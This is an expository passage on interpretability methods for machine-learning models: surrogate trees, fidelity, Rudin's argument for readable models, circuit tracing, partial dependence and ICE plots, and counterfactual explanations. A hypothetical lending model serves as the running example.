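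One of their problems is to find the smallest sufficient reason, the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take. For the refused applicant, this set is income and contract. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, added a global version, which is to find the smallest set of features whose values settle the decision in every possible case.

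| Type of model | Smallest set for one case | Smallest set for all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Tractable | Hard |
| Decision tree | Hard | Tractable |
| Neural network | Harder still | Hard |

A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. To explain one prediction, an algorithm can rank the features by their contributions and keep the largest. To explain the whole model, it has to find out whether any combination of the other features brings the total so close to the threshold that a feature with a small weight could change the prediction. This is as hard as deciding whether some of the numbers in a long list add up to a given target.

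With a decision tree, one case can have an enormous number of minimal sufficient sets, meaning sufficient sets from which no feature can be removed. These can differ in size, so finding the smallest requires a search. For all cases together, there is only one minimal sufficient set, and it contains every feature that ever affects the decision. An algorithm can find it by going through the features in any order and dropping each one that the decision never needs.

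If the model is a decision tree, a regulator can quickly determine whether the postcode could ever change a decision. For a neural network, finding all the features that could ever change a decision requires running a program that proves properties of networks about once per feature, and each run may take very long. Even for a network, it is easy to check whether changing only the postcode would alter one applicant's decision. Finding the fewest changes that would reverse that decision is tractable for trees and linear classifiers but hard for networks.

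These results describe the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to explain. They also measure computing time, not human understanding, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. A tree's global set may take only a second to compute but still be hard to understand because it contains 200 features.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, similarly object that the strict global definition often produces sets containing nearly every feature. They relax it: they fix the features in the set, redraw the others from the population, and require only that the decision stay the same with a chosen probability, averaged over all cases. If the population is a fixed dataset and the model makes predictions quickly, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a set from which nothing can be removed without the probability falling below the chosen level. The corresponding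 task for one case remains hard for neural networks and for models that combine many trees.

The lending example shows why averaging helps. For a high earner with a temporary contract in district −1, where only 10% have high incomes, the probability of refusal is 50% given the contract alone. It drops to 10% given the district as well, because most temporary workers there are low earners, whom the lender approves. So for one person, adding a feature can make the explanation worse, and an algorithm that removes features one at a time may stop at a set from which it could still remove two together. Averaged over all applicants, adding the district raises the probability of the same decision from 50% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Bassan and colleagues prove that adding a feature never lowers this average, so their algorithm never stops at such a set.

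The relaxed definition also allows some odd explanations. If a regulator required a probability of 80%, contract and district would count as a sufficient explanation of the whole lending model, although the model never uses the district. Income and contract would also qualify, with a probability of 100%. The algorithm would find this second pair, because it starts with all three features and first removes the district, whose removal lowers the probability least.

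## Can a decision tree or another simple model stand in for the complicated one?

A decision tree sorts cases into groups through a series of questions and makes the same prediction for every case in a group. A lender could use a tree as its model, so that people could read how it makes predictions. An auditor could fit a tree to the predictions of a model that nobody can read, and study the tree instead. Studying the tree helps only if it resembles the model in the respect the auditor cares about.

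### How a tree grows

Most programs grow trees greedily, as Leo Breiman and colleagues described in *Classification and Regression Trees* (1984). The program tries every available question on the whole group and keeps the one that reduces the prediction error most. It then does the same within each resulting group and never goes back to change an earlier question.

For the scores in the lending example, there are three possible first questions:

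| First question | Average scores of the two groups | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 and 40 | 0.20 |
| Postcode | 58 and 42 | 0.13 |
| Contract | 50 and 50 | 0.00 |

The program splits on income first. A tree with only this split gives every high earner 60 and every low earner 40, which accounts for 100 of the total variance of 500. If the program then splits both groups by contract, the tree gives the exact scores of 80, 40, 20 and 60 without using the postcode, and R² rises to 1.00.

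A first question about contract looks worthless, although contract changes every applicant's score by 40 points. This happens because a greedy program evaluates each question by itself, so it can miss features that matter only in combination. If the formula were 50 + 20·x1·x2, no first question would reduce the error, and a program that stopped when it found no improvement would predict 50 for everyone.

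This problem does arise if the program predicts the lender's decisions instead of the scores. The Gini index, a common measure of how mixed a group of yes/no outcomes is, equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the two outcomes. The lender approves half of all applicants, so the index is 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5. As in the search for anchors, no single condition changes the approval rate, so the index stays at 0.5 whichever question comes first.

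In a random sample of applicants, the shares would differ slightly from one half, and chance would determine the tree's first question, which could be about postcode. In district +1, where 90% have high incomes, the lender approves 90% of permanent workers and refuses 90% of temporary ones, so the program would split on contract next and income last. The finished tree would reproduce every decision, yet its first question would be about a feature that the lender's model ignores.

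### The path as a reason

To explain a tree's prediction, we follow the case from the first question to the last and list the answers. If the tree starts with income, the refused applicant's path is "high income, temporary contract", but if it starts with postcode, her path is "district +1, temporary contract, high income". The second path includes the district even though a high income and a temporary contract are enough to guarantee a refusal.

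A path through a decision tree can contain redundant conditions, which can be dropped because the remaining conditions already settle the prediction. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found such conditions in textbook examples and even in trees that other researchers had optimised to be small. One of these trees classifies noughts and crosses positions and has a path that checks five squares when two are enough.

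They also grew trees of at most six levels on public datasets, using a commercial program designed for interpretability. On a lending dataset, 73% of the paths contained a redundant condition, and on average a quarter of the features on those paths were unnecessary. Across the datasets, the share of paths with a redundant condition ranged from 0% to 86%.

Better software cannot always avoid this. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has at least one of ten warning flags. A tree that reproduces this rule exactly has to test the flags one at a time. A person who has only the last flag tested gets a path with ten conditions, nine of them for flags she doesn't have, although the tenth alone is enough for a refusal. Izza and colleagues prove that every exact tree for this kind of rule has such a path, for any number of flags.

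A program can remove redundant conditions by dropping them one at a time and checking whether the remaining ones still rule out every path that leads to a different prediction. If they do, the dropped condition stays out. Otherwise, the program puts it back. This takes very little time, but it may not find the shortest explanation. Finding that is the hard problem described in the previous section.

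Another limit is that a tree small enough to read may be too small to predict well. A tree with six levels has up to 64 paths, which a patient reader could work through. On a letter-recognition dataset, the six-level tree used all 64 paths and was right only 58% of the time. A tree with 20 levels could have more than a million paths.

### Fitting a tree to a network's answers

A surrogate is a simple model fitted to another model's predictions instead of to real outcomes. Researchers also call this distillation, with the original model as the "teacher" and the surrogate as the "student". The teacher can label any case, including invented ones, so there is no limit on the amount of training data.

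An early and influential program of this kind was TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, designed for neural networks. It works as follows:

1. The network labels all the training cases.
2. TREPAN chooses which group to divide next. It multiplies the share of cases that reach a group by the share of those cases on which tree and network disagree. A group with 10% of cases and 50% disagreement (0.05) comes before one with 40% of cases and 10% disagreement (0.04).
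3. It invents further cases that satisfy all the conditions leading to that group, until it has at least 1,000, and the network labels them too.
4. It finds the best single question and tries to extend it into a condition such as "at least two of these three statements are true".
5. It stops dividing a group once nearly all its cases have the same label, and stops altogether when the tree has 15 questions.

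Without the third step, the lower questions in a tree would depend on the few real cases that reach them. Craven and Shavlik tested the program on four datasets. Fidelity is the share of test cases on which the extracted tree and the network agreed.

| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary tree | Accuracy of the extracted tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
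| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

These networks had at most 40 hidden units, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. Still, the extracted trees predicted real outcomes better than trees grown directly from the data. On protein-coding DNA, they averaged 10 questions instead of 155, though each question could combine several conditions.

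TREPAN draws each feature of an invented case separately, which can produce unrealistic combinations. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) instead describes the data as a mixture of clusters and draws new cases from those, which preserves some of the relations between features. The program then grows a tree greedily, sampling new cases at each node and labelling them with the black box.

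On all twelve problems in the main comparison, these trees matched the black box more closely than trees fitted without invented cases. The gains were often small. For a forest of trees that classified breast tumours, the F1 score, which here measures agreement with the forest on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.945 to 0.957. For a program that drives a simulated car up a hill, the tree chose the same action as the program 81.3% of the time, up from 78.6%.

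Bastani and colleagues got their most useful result from a model of diabetes risk. The extracted tree showed that, for patients over 50 with high cholesterol, several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, lowered the predicted risk. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor, who might have advised them on preventing diabetes. The researchers confirmed that the pattern was in both the black box and the data. The model would therefore have steered preventive care away from people who needed it. An average over all patients would have hidden this effect, because it occurred only in that group.

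The tree was a good source of hypotheses here, and the researchers checked what it suggested against the original model. But they also make the stronger claim that a tree which approximates a black box well "mirrors the computation" inside it. The tree that starts with postcode is a counterexample, because it matches all of the lender's decisions but splits on a feature that the lender doesn't use to make them.

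### Trees that change when the sample changes

A small change in the data can change a tree's first question and therefore everything below it. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, tried to prevent this when the tree stands in for another model. Before accepting a question, their program estimates the probability that a fresh set of invented cases would lead it to choose a different one. If that probability is too high, it generates more cases. The number it needs grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two best questions, so a gap one-tenth as large requires about a hundred times as many cases.

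In one simulation, 100 trees were extracted from the same black box. Their structure varied when at most 10,000 invented cases were used per question, but all 100 trees were the same when up to a million were used. Average agreement with the black box was about 95% and hardly improved as the number of cases rose, so a fidelity score would not have shown that an explanation depended on chance.

They also shortened a questionnaire for severe depression from 88 questions to at most five, and the short version agreed with the original model for 90% of patients. Even with up to 500,000 invented cases per question, the most common tree appeared in only 86 of 100 runs.

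Whether this matters depends on how the tree is used. Zhou and colleagues point out that if a clinic uses the short questionnaire to make its diagnoses, the tree is an accurate explanation of those diagnoses, even if its shape is partly due to chance. If the clinic still uses the original model, and the tree is meant to show how that model reaches its diagnoses, getting a different tree on each run is a serious problem. Their method also keeps the black box fixed, so it doesn't show whether retraining it would lead to a different tree. No number of cases can break an exact tie, such as the one in the lender's decisions.

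### High fidelity through the wrong feature

Suppose an auditor has the lender's scores along with each applicant's contract and postcode, but not their income. The best surrogate gives each group its average score:

| Contract | District | Surrogate's score | Actual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | +1 | 74 | 80 for 90%, 20 for 10% |
| Permanent | −1 | 26 | 20 for 90%, 80 for 10% |
| Temporary | +1 | 42 | 40 for 90%, 60 for 10% |
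| Temporary | −1 | 58 | 60 for 90%, 40 for 10% |

These scores have a variance of 320, so R² is 320/500 = 0.64. That is more than three times the R² of the one-question tree, which uses only income, a feature that is in the model. If the surrogate also approves anyone who scores above 50, it agrees with 90% of the lender's decisions.

The surrogate does this by using postcode as a substitute for income. If the refused applicant's file listed district −1, the surrogate would raise her score from 42 to 58 and approve her, while the lender's model would still give her 40. Fidelity is evidence about a model's predictions, not about which features it uses to make them. More data would not fix this, because the surrogate is already the best possible one for these two features.

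Fidelity also depends on the cases used to measure it. If the auditor could run the model on invented applicants and drew their postcodes independently of their incomes, as TREPAN would, postcode would no longer help predict the model's output. The best surrogate based on contract and postcode would then predict 50 for everybody, with an R² of zero.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, developed a method for auditors who cannot run the model at all and have only a table of people, their scores and what later happened to them. They fit one readable model to the scores and a second to the real outcomes, then look for differences. Both are additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the results:

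prediction = constant + h1(x1) + h2(x2) + …

where each curve h can have any shape. The sum can also include terms for pairs of features. Because the parts simply add up, an auditor can subtract one model's curve for age from the other's, whereas there is no obvious way to subtract one tree from another.

The method worked where the researchers could check it. The Chicago police published risk scores along with 16 features, and said their model used only eight of them. The model trained to copy the scores gave weight to those eight and almost none to the others, which included race and sex. Another copy, trained on scores from a simple published formula for police stops in New York, recovered the formula's weights of 3, 1 and 1 exactly.

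In these tests, the features that the model used were available to the copy. An additive copy of the lending scores, given all three features but no pairs, would be 50 + 10·x1, where x1 is income. This correctly leaves out postcode but wrongly leaves out contract, so a feature's curve can be flat in the copy even though the model uses that feature. Adding a term for each pair would recover the true formula. If income were unavailable, the copy would become 50 + 8·x3, which depends only on postcode.

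Tan and colleagues therefore also test for missing features. If the table lacks something that affects both the scores and the outcomes, the two fitted models should tend to make their largest errors on the same people. They found a weak correlation between the two models' errors for COMPAS, the American re-arrest score, but little or none for three other scores. COMPAS was also hard to copy. Even a flexible black-box model was typically off by about two points on the ten-point COMPAS scale, and adding 3,000 people to the data barely helped.

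### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

The best-known dispute about surrogates concerns COMPAS. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the American news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica fitted a model to the COMPAS scores and found that race helped to predict them even after accounting for age and criminal record.

Rudin objects that this fitted model did not explain COMPAS. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a copy of the scores may rely on race even if COMPAS does not. She thinks COMPAS is probably nonlinear. If so, a linear copy could not fully account for the effects of age and criminal history, and race could account for some of the remaining variation in the scores. The lending surrogate shows that such a substitution can happen, and the evidence of missing features makes it more plausible for COMPAS.

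But her objection applies to only part of ProPublica's case. ProPublica also reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated about 45% of Black people but only 23% of white people as higher-risk. That comparison requires no theory about what information the tool uses, and ProPublica itself noted that race was not among the tool's questions. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups have different re-arrest rates, so the disagreement was largely about what fairness requires.

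Rudin argues that if an explanation matched a black box perfectly, one could use the explanation and discard the black box. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong for some cases, and a person who relies on it cannot tell whether hers is one of them. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten. Rudin would call such explanations "summaries of predictions". For decisions with serious consequences, she would use a model that people can read from the start.

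She gives practical reasons too. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and a judge who could read the model would know to take that into account. Models with many inputs are also more prone to data-entry errors. If clerks enter each of 130 factors wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). An organisation that explains a black box with a surrogate also has two models to check instead of one.

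The usual objection to readable models, which Bastani and colleagues share, is that using one often means losing accuracy. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must suffer, at least for tables of meaningful features. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, then finding and correcting faults in the data, which was easier with a readable model.

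TREPAN's results give some support to both sides. Ordinary trees were 3 to 13.5 percentage points less accurate than the networks, which is a real loss. But the trees extracted from the networks came within 3 points, so there were more accurate readable models that the usual algorithm had failed to find. Rudin accepts that black boxes can be useful during development, so using one to train a readable model seems consistent with her position.

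*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, restates her proposed rule for decisions that deeply affect people's lives. An organisation could use a black box only if it proved that no interpretable model had similar accuracy. According to the survey, this would probably rule out black boxes for nearly all such decisions. That is largely because the organisation would bear the burden of proof, and it is far harder to show that no good interpretable model exists than to show that one does.

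In *Position*, a paper on the purposes of explanation, Biecek and Samek (2024) reject the division into readable models and black boxes. They say that even ten parameters can make a model hard to analyse, and that calling a model transparent gives the illusion that it is correct and unbiased. The redundant paths that Izza and colleagues found support the first point. Still, Rudin herself describes interpretability as a spectrum that depends on the field, and bias is easier to detect in a tree than in a network.

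More importantly, her dilemma applies only to explanations that try to copy the whole model. An explanation that makes a limited claim can be entirely correct without replacing the model. For example, "Changing the postcode never changes a score" is true of the lending model, although nobody could use it to calculate a score. Surrogates fitted around a single case, which a later section covers, still leave open how far their claims extend.

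### Replacing the parts of a network

Nobody has a readable model that can do what a large language model does, so Rudin's advice to use a readable model instead can't be followed there. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain networks through the internal steps that produce their output. One of their tools is also a surrogate, but it replaces some of the network's internal parts instead of imitating only its final answers.

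In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built what they call a replacement model. A language model predicts the next piece of text by passing information through many layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a second part, which processes the information at each position. The researchers kept the attention parts and replaced the second parts with a new network, whose internal units they call features (the word here does not mean inputs such as income). They trained the network to reproduce the outputs of the parts it replaced while keeping only a few features active at a time, because such features are often easier to interpret.

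For a small model with 18 layers, the largest replacement chose the same next token as the original for about half of a varied set of prompts. That is low compared with TREPAN, but the task is much harder because there are thousands of possible tokens instead of two classes, and errors in early layers can accumulate in later ones.

To study one prompt, the researchers keep the original model's attention pattern fixed. At each layer and position, they add an error term to the replacement, which is the original part's output minus the replacement's. The corrected version gives exactly the original output, but this isn't evidence for the explanation, because the error terms would guarantee a match even if the features were useless. The error terms represent the part of the computation that the features don't capture, so an explanation that relies mostly on error terms explains little.

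The evidence must come from experiments on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found features related to Texas between the question and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced the activity of these features with activity related to California, the model answered "Sacramento". They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those explanations covered only part of the mechanism.

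### Same answers, different mechanism

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two standards for an explanation. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match what happens inside the model, layer by layer. A TREPAN tree is built only to match the model's outputs.

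Suppose networks A and B use two of the equivalent formulas for the lending score. A computes 30 + 10·x1 + 20·|x1 + x2|, and B computes 70 + 10·x1 − 20·|x1 − x2|. Each network has one unit for when the expression inside the absolute value is positive and another for when it is negative. The same two-level tree is a perfect surrogate for both networks.

For the refused applicant, x1 = +1 and x2 = −1. In network A the sum is 0, so neither unit responds and she scores 30 + 10 = 40, without the bonus that high earners with permanent contracts receive. In network B the difference is 2, so one unit responds and takes 40 points off a score of 80. Switching off that unit would raise her score to 80, while switching off either unit in network A would leave it at 40.

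She has little reason to care which network the lender uses, because her score and her options are the same with either. The difference does matter to an engineer who wants to modify the network. It would also matter if the lender introduced a new type of contract and coded it as 2. A high earner with that contract would score 100 in network A and 60 in network B, and no test on the existing types would have revealed this.

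In a large network, finding the mechanism is much harder than switching off one of two units. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims about language models, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers often claim more than their experiments support. Suppose that activity in one layer predicts whether a model will decline a harmful request. That is only a correlation, and an earlier layer might cause both. If changing the activity makes the model decline more often, the activity has an effect under the conditions tested. But it may not be the only mechanism, and it may not work the same way on new kinds of requests.

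Joshi and colleagues point out that a program that learns to describe a network's activity with a few active features finds one description that fits well, but others might fit equally well. They therefore want researchers to state exactly which quantity they are estimating and which alternative accounts their evidence cannot exclude. An auditor with a surrogate tree faces a similar problem, since trees with different questions can match the same predictions. Access to a network's interior rules out some alternatives, but usually not all.

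Mechanistic research also assumes that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn, a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism. Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about compressing a trained network are a reason to question it, but cases such as the Texas features suggest that it holds for at least some of what a network does.

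## How does the prediction move when one feature changes?

We can find out how the prediction responds to a change in one feature by running the model on cases where only that feature is altered. This is a smaller task than describing the whole network or building a surrogate for it, and it doesn't require seeing inside the model.

### The average response

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced the best-known tool for this, partial dependence, in a long paper about building models from many small trees. The partial dependence of a feature at a value v is the average prediction when every case has the value v for that feature and keeps its own values for the rest:

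PD(v) = [f(v, z₁) + f(v, z₂) + … + f(v, z_N)] / N

Here N is the number of cases, and zᵢ stands for all the other features of case i. A program computes it like this:

1. Pick a feature and a value, such as high income.
2. Give every case that value and leave the other features alone.
3. Run the model on the altered cases and average the predictions.
4. Repeat for other values along a grid, and join the averages into a curve.

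In the lending example, if everyone has a high income, the half with permanent contracts score 80 and the half with temporary ones score 40, so the average is 60. If everyone has a low income, the two halves score 20 and 60, and the average is 40. The same steps for the other features give this table:

| Feature | Partial dependence at −1 | Partial dependence at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Income (low, high) | 40 | 60 |
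| Contract (temporary, permanent) | 50 | 50 |
| Postcode (two districts) | 50 | 50 |

The partial dependence curve for postcode is flat, although the average scores in the two districts are 42 and 58. Step 2 changes a person's district but not their income, so the curve for postcode does not include the effect of income. Friedman chose this way of averaging for that reason, and a later section covers its drawbacks.

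But contract is flat as well, and changing it moves every applicant's score by 40 points. The table doesn't show whether a flat feature never matters or has effects that cancel out. It also doesn't show which model produced it, because the additive copy in the previous section, 50 + 10·x1, has the same partial dependence for all three features but makes very different predictions.

Friedman acknowledged this limit in *Greedy Function Approximation*, where he called the average a useful summary if the shape of the response does not depend too strongly on the other features. He also said the average describes the response completely if the model adds the feature's contribution to a function of the other features, or multiplies the two. The claim about multiplication fails when the other factor's mean is zero, because averaging scales the true shape by that mean. In the model 20·x1·x2, for example,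 contract multiplies income, but contract's partial dependence is zero everywhere because income is +1 for half the applicants and −1 for the other half.

One remedy is to vary two features together. Friedman modelled the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from the concentrations of other elements and the type of region where each garnet was found. When either gallium or zirconium was at its lowest, the prediction hardly depended on the other, but the effect of each grew as the other increased. For the lending model, varying income and contract together recovers all four scores. However, 30 features form 435 pairs, and a plot of two features still averages over any interaction with a third. Friedman also suggested plotting the response for a few randomly chosen cases and comparing these curves with the average.

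### One curve per case

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, developed individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, which draw such a curve for every case. The curve for case i is simply

ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, zᵢ)

and the average of all the curves at each v is the partial dependence.

The lending model's ICE plot for income has two kinds of curve. As income rises, the score rises from 20 to 80 for applicants with a permanent contract and falls from 60 to 40 for those with a temporary one. The average, a rise of 20 points, has the wrong sign for half the applicants and is only a third of the true change for the other half. When the contract changes from temporary to permanent, the curves rise from 40 to 80 for high earners and fall from 60 to 20 for low earners. Every curve for postcode is flat, so the ICE plots distinguish contract from postcode, which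 partial dependence could not do.

Averages are sometimes less misleading than this. *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (Grömping, 2020) uses the model 200 + x1 − 0.5·x2 + 0.1·x1·x2, in which raising x2 by one unit changes the prediction by −0.5 + 0.1·x1. Since x1 averages 10 in the example, the partial dependence of x2 rises by 0.5 per unit. The individual slope is negative only where x1 is below 5, which is fewer than one case in a hundred with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 2. The average therefore has the right sign for nearly every case, though the slope is 0.1 at x1 = 6 and 0.9 at x1 = 14.

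Real plots may contain hundreds of curves that start at different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare. Goldstein and colleagues therefore offer two variants. The first, a centred plot, subtracts from each curve its value at a reference point, usually the lowest or highest value of the feature. With low income as the reference, permanent workers' curves go from 0 to +60 and temporary workers' from 0 to −20. This makes the differences in effect obvious but hides the fact that temporary workers started from a higher score.

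A derivative plot shows the slope of each curve at each point, which makes it clear where in the feature's range an interaction occurs. In a model of house prices in Boston, the slopes for the average age of homes stayed near zero for every neighbourhood up to an age of about 60. Above that, they were positive for some neighbourhoods and negative for others. If a feature does not interact with any other, the ordinary curves are parallel, the centred curves all coincide, and so do the slope curves.

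Only one point on each curve comes from the real case. The rest come from altered cases, some of which may combine feature values that never occur together.

### A treatment that seemed to make no difference

Goldstein and colleagues tried the method on a clinical trial of depression treatments. They used the 156 patients who had received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. Their model predicted each patient's score after 15 weeks on the Hamilton scale, where lower means less depressed. Its features were the treatment and 37 other facts about the patient, such as age, income and medical history.

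The partial dependence plot for treatment was flat, which agreed with an earlier analysis that had found no significant difference between therapy and the drug. But the ICE curves crossed, and switching from therapy to the drug changed the predicted score by anything from −3 to +3 points, depending on the patient. That six-point spread is almost 20% of the range of observed scores, and the researchers considered it highly clinically significant. Colouring the curves by marital status showed that the model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

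A flexible model can also produce crossing curves by fitting noise. To check for this, the researchers fitted a model in which treatment had the same effect on everyone. They created 19 artificial datasets from it by shuffling the signs of its errors, refitted the flexible model to each, and placed the real plot among the 19 resulting plots. If there were no interaction, a viewer would have a one in 20 chance of picking out the real plot. They judged that it clearly stood out. The same test was much less convincing for a model of wine quality, where a viewer could easily have mistaken the real acidity plot for an artificial one.

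The test supports the claim that the treatments suit different patients, but it does not single out marital status, one of many characteristics the researchers could have used to colour the curves. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review of these methods, warns that differences between curves may reflect noise, overfitting or limited data rather than real differences between patients. With 156 patients and 38 features, that is a serious possibility. The curves still show exactly what the fitted model would predict, and a clinic planning to use the model would need to know that its recommendations depended on whether a patient was married.

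### Sorting the curves into regions

ICE curves show that a feature interacts with another, but not which one. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) also describes a "spaghetti plot" problem, in which the curves spread widely around a nearly flat average and are hard to interpret. Colouring the curves by the value of a second feature helps if the analyst guesses the right feature.

*REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) automated the guess. The method centres each curve on its own mean, so that only its shape matters, and adds up the squared distances between the curves and their average along the grid. It then grows a tree greedily, as in the previous section, but at each step it keeps the split on one of the other features that leaves the smallest total distance within the two groups. This produces a few regions, each with a rule that describes it and its own partial dependence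 curve.

For income in the lending example, the centred curves run from −30 to +30 for permanent workers and from +10 to −10 for temporary ones. Their average runs from −10 to +10, so every curve is 20 points away from it at both ends. Splitting by contract reduces this distance to zero. Splitting by postcode achieves nothing, because both districts have the same mix of contracts. The results for both interacting features are:

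| Curves for | Cases split by | Share of the squared distance removed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Contract | 100% |
| Income | Postcode | 0% |
| Contract | Income | 100% |
| Contract | Postcode | 64% |

The last row shows what would happen if an auditor could not group applicants by income. The program would group them by postcode instead, and would report that a permanent contract adds 32 points in one district and subtracts 32 in the other, although the model ignores districts. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) warns that methods of this kind may split on a feature that merely correlates with the one that interacts.

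REPID worked well on simulated data in which Herbinger and colleagues made the slope for one feature −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on two other features. It found both of those features, in the right order of importance, and its four regions removed 97.5% of the squared distance. On real data, the regions separate the curves less cleanly. In a model of survival on the *Titanic*, the average curve for age fell until about 20 and then levelled off. When the passengers were split into regions, the predicted chance of survival dropped steeply between infancy and the twenties for men in the middle and lower classes, but was high at every age for women who travelled in the upper or middle class or paid a high fare. These regions removed 64% of the distance, so a passenger's own curve could still differ a good deal from the curve for their region.

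REPID finds different regions for each feature, which becomes confusing when there are many features. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) presents GADGET, which looks for one set of regions that suits several features together. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, a single split between working and non-working days removed 88% of the variation caused by interactions between the type of day and the hour. The average over all days had hidden that non-working days followed the opposite trend to working days, when rentals peaked at rush hour and fell around noon and in the afternoon.

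The researchers also fitted a model to the risk categories that COMPAS, the American re-arrest tool, gave 3,373 defendants. Averaged over all of them, the predicted risk was only slightly higher for Black than for white defendants. When GADGET split the defendants by age and number of earlier crimes, the gap was larger in two of the four groups: people over 32 with a longer record, and younger people with a short one. An auditor who saw only the average could have dismissed the difference as small. But as the researchers note, this was a model of COMPAS scores and not COMPAS itself, so Rudin's objection to ProPublica's model applies here too.

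Strong correlations between features can also make GADGET split on the wrong feature. In one simulation, two features had a correlation of 0.9, and only one of them was the right one to split on. When the underlying model was a neural network, the version based on partial dependence split on the wrong feature in 30% of runs. A version based on accumulated local effects (described in a later section) split on the right one every time.

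The number of regions a model needs depends on how its effects vary. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) generalised the earlier programs in *GRANITE*. For another model of bicycle rentals, they found that 30% of the gap between individual curves and their regional average remained after one level of splits, 12% after two and 4% after three, which can produce up to eight regions. They say the approach works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends. Grömping's model is a hard case because the slope for x2 changes continuously with x1. Splitting the cases at the average of x1 would remove about 64% of the squared distance, but each half would still contain a continuous range of slopes.

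### Which change would alter the decision?

An applicant who only wants to know what would have got her the loan has little use for a region. Her own ICE curves already show the two answers found earlier. A permanent contract would raise her prediction to 80, and a low income would raise it to 60, both above the approval threshold of 50.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people this kind of answer as a counterfactual explanation, in which all other features stay constant. In its example, a person with an annual income of £30,000 was refused a loan but would have received it with an income of £45,000.

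When there are many features, a program has to search for the change. Wachter and colleagues look for an altered case x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original case, y′ is the desired output, and d measures how far the two cases are apart. The program increases the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′. Their suggested distance takes the absolute change in each feature, divides it by how much that feature typically varies in the data, and adds up the results. Dividing makes grades and exam marks comparable, and absolute changes tend to give answers that alter only a few features.

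The choice of distance strongly affects which changes the search proposes. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race, then searched for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the search treated race as a number and proposed values such as 0.3. When they allowed only the two real categories, it proposed earlier grades of 8.4 and −1.6 for students whose actual grades were between 2.4 and 3.7. With the suggested distance, it kept earlier grades the same and changed the exam score, and for the two Black students in their table it also changed race to white.

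That last result is good evidence that the network's predictions for those students depended on race. But a feature's absence from a counterfactual doesn't show that the prediction was independent of it, because, as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual lists only some of the features that matter. If the lender told the applicant only about the permanent contract, she could not conclude that her income was irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend offering several different counterfactuals.

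### True of the model, bad as advice

Anyone who can run the model can confirm that both of the refused applicant's counterfactuals are true, but running it cannot establish whether either is good advice.

Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting, which aims to change a past decision, from "recourse", the usual term for acting on an explanation, which aims to change a future one. The search described above changes each feature as if it had no influence on the others. This assumption is often right for contesting. If a clerk recorded the applicant's contract wrongly, correcting that entry changes nothing else in the file, and her score becomes exactly 80. Wachter and colleagues defend their method partly on this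 ground.

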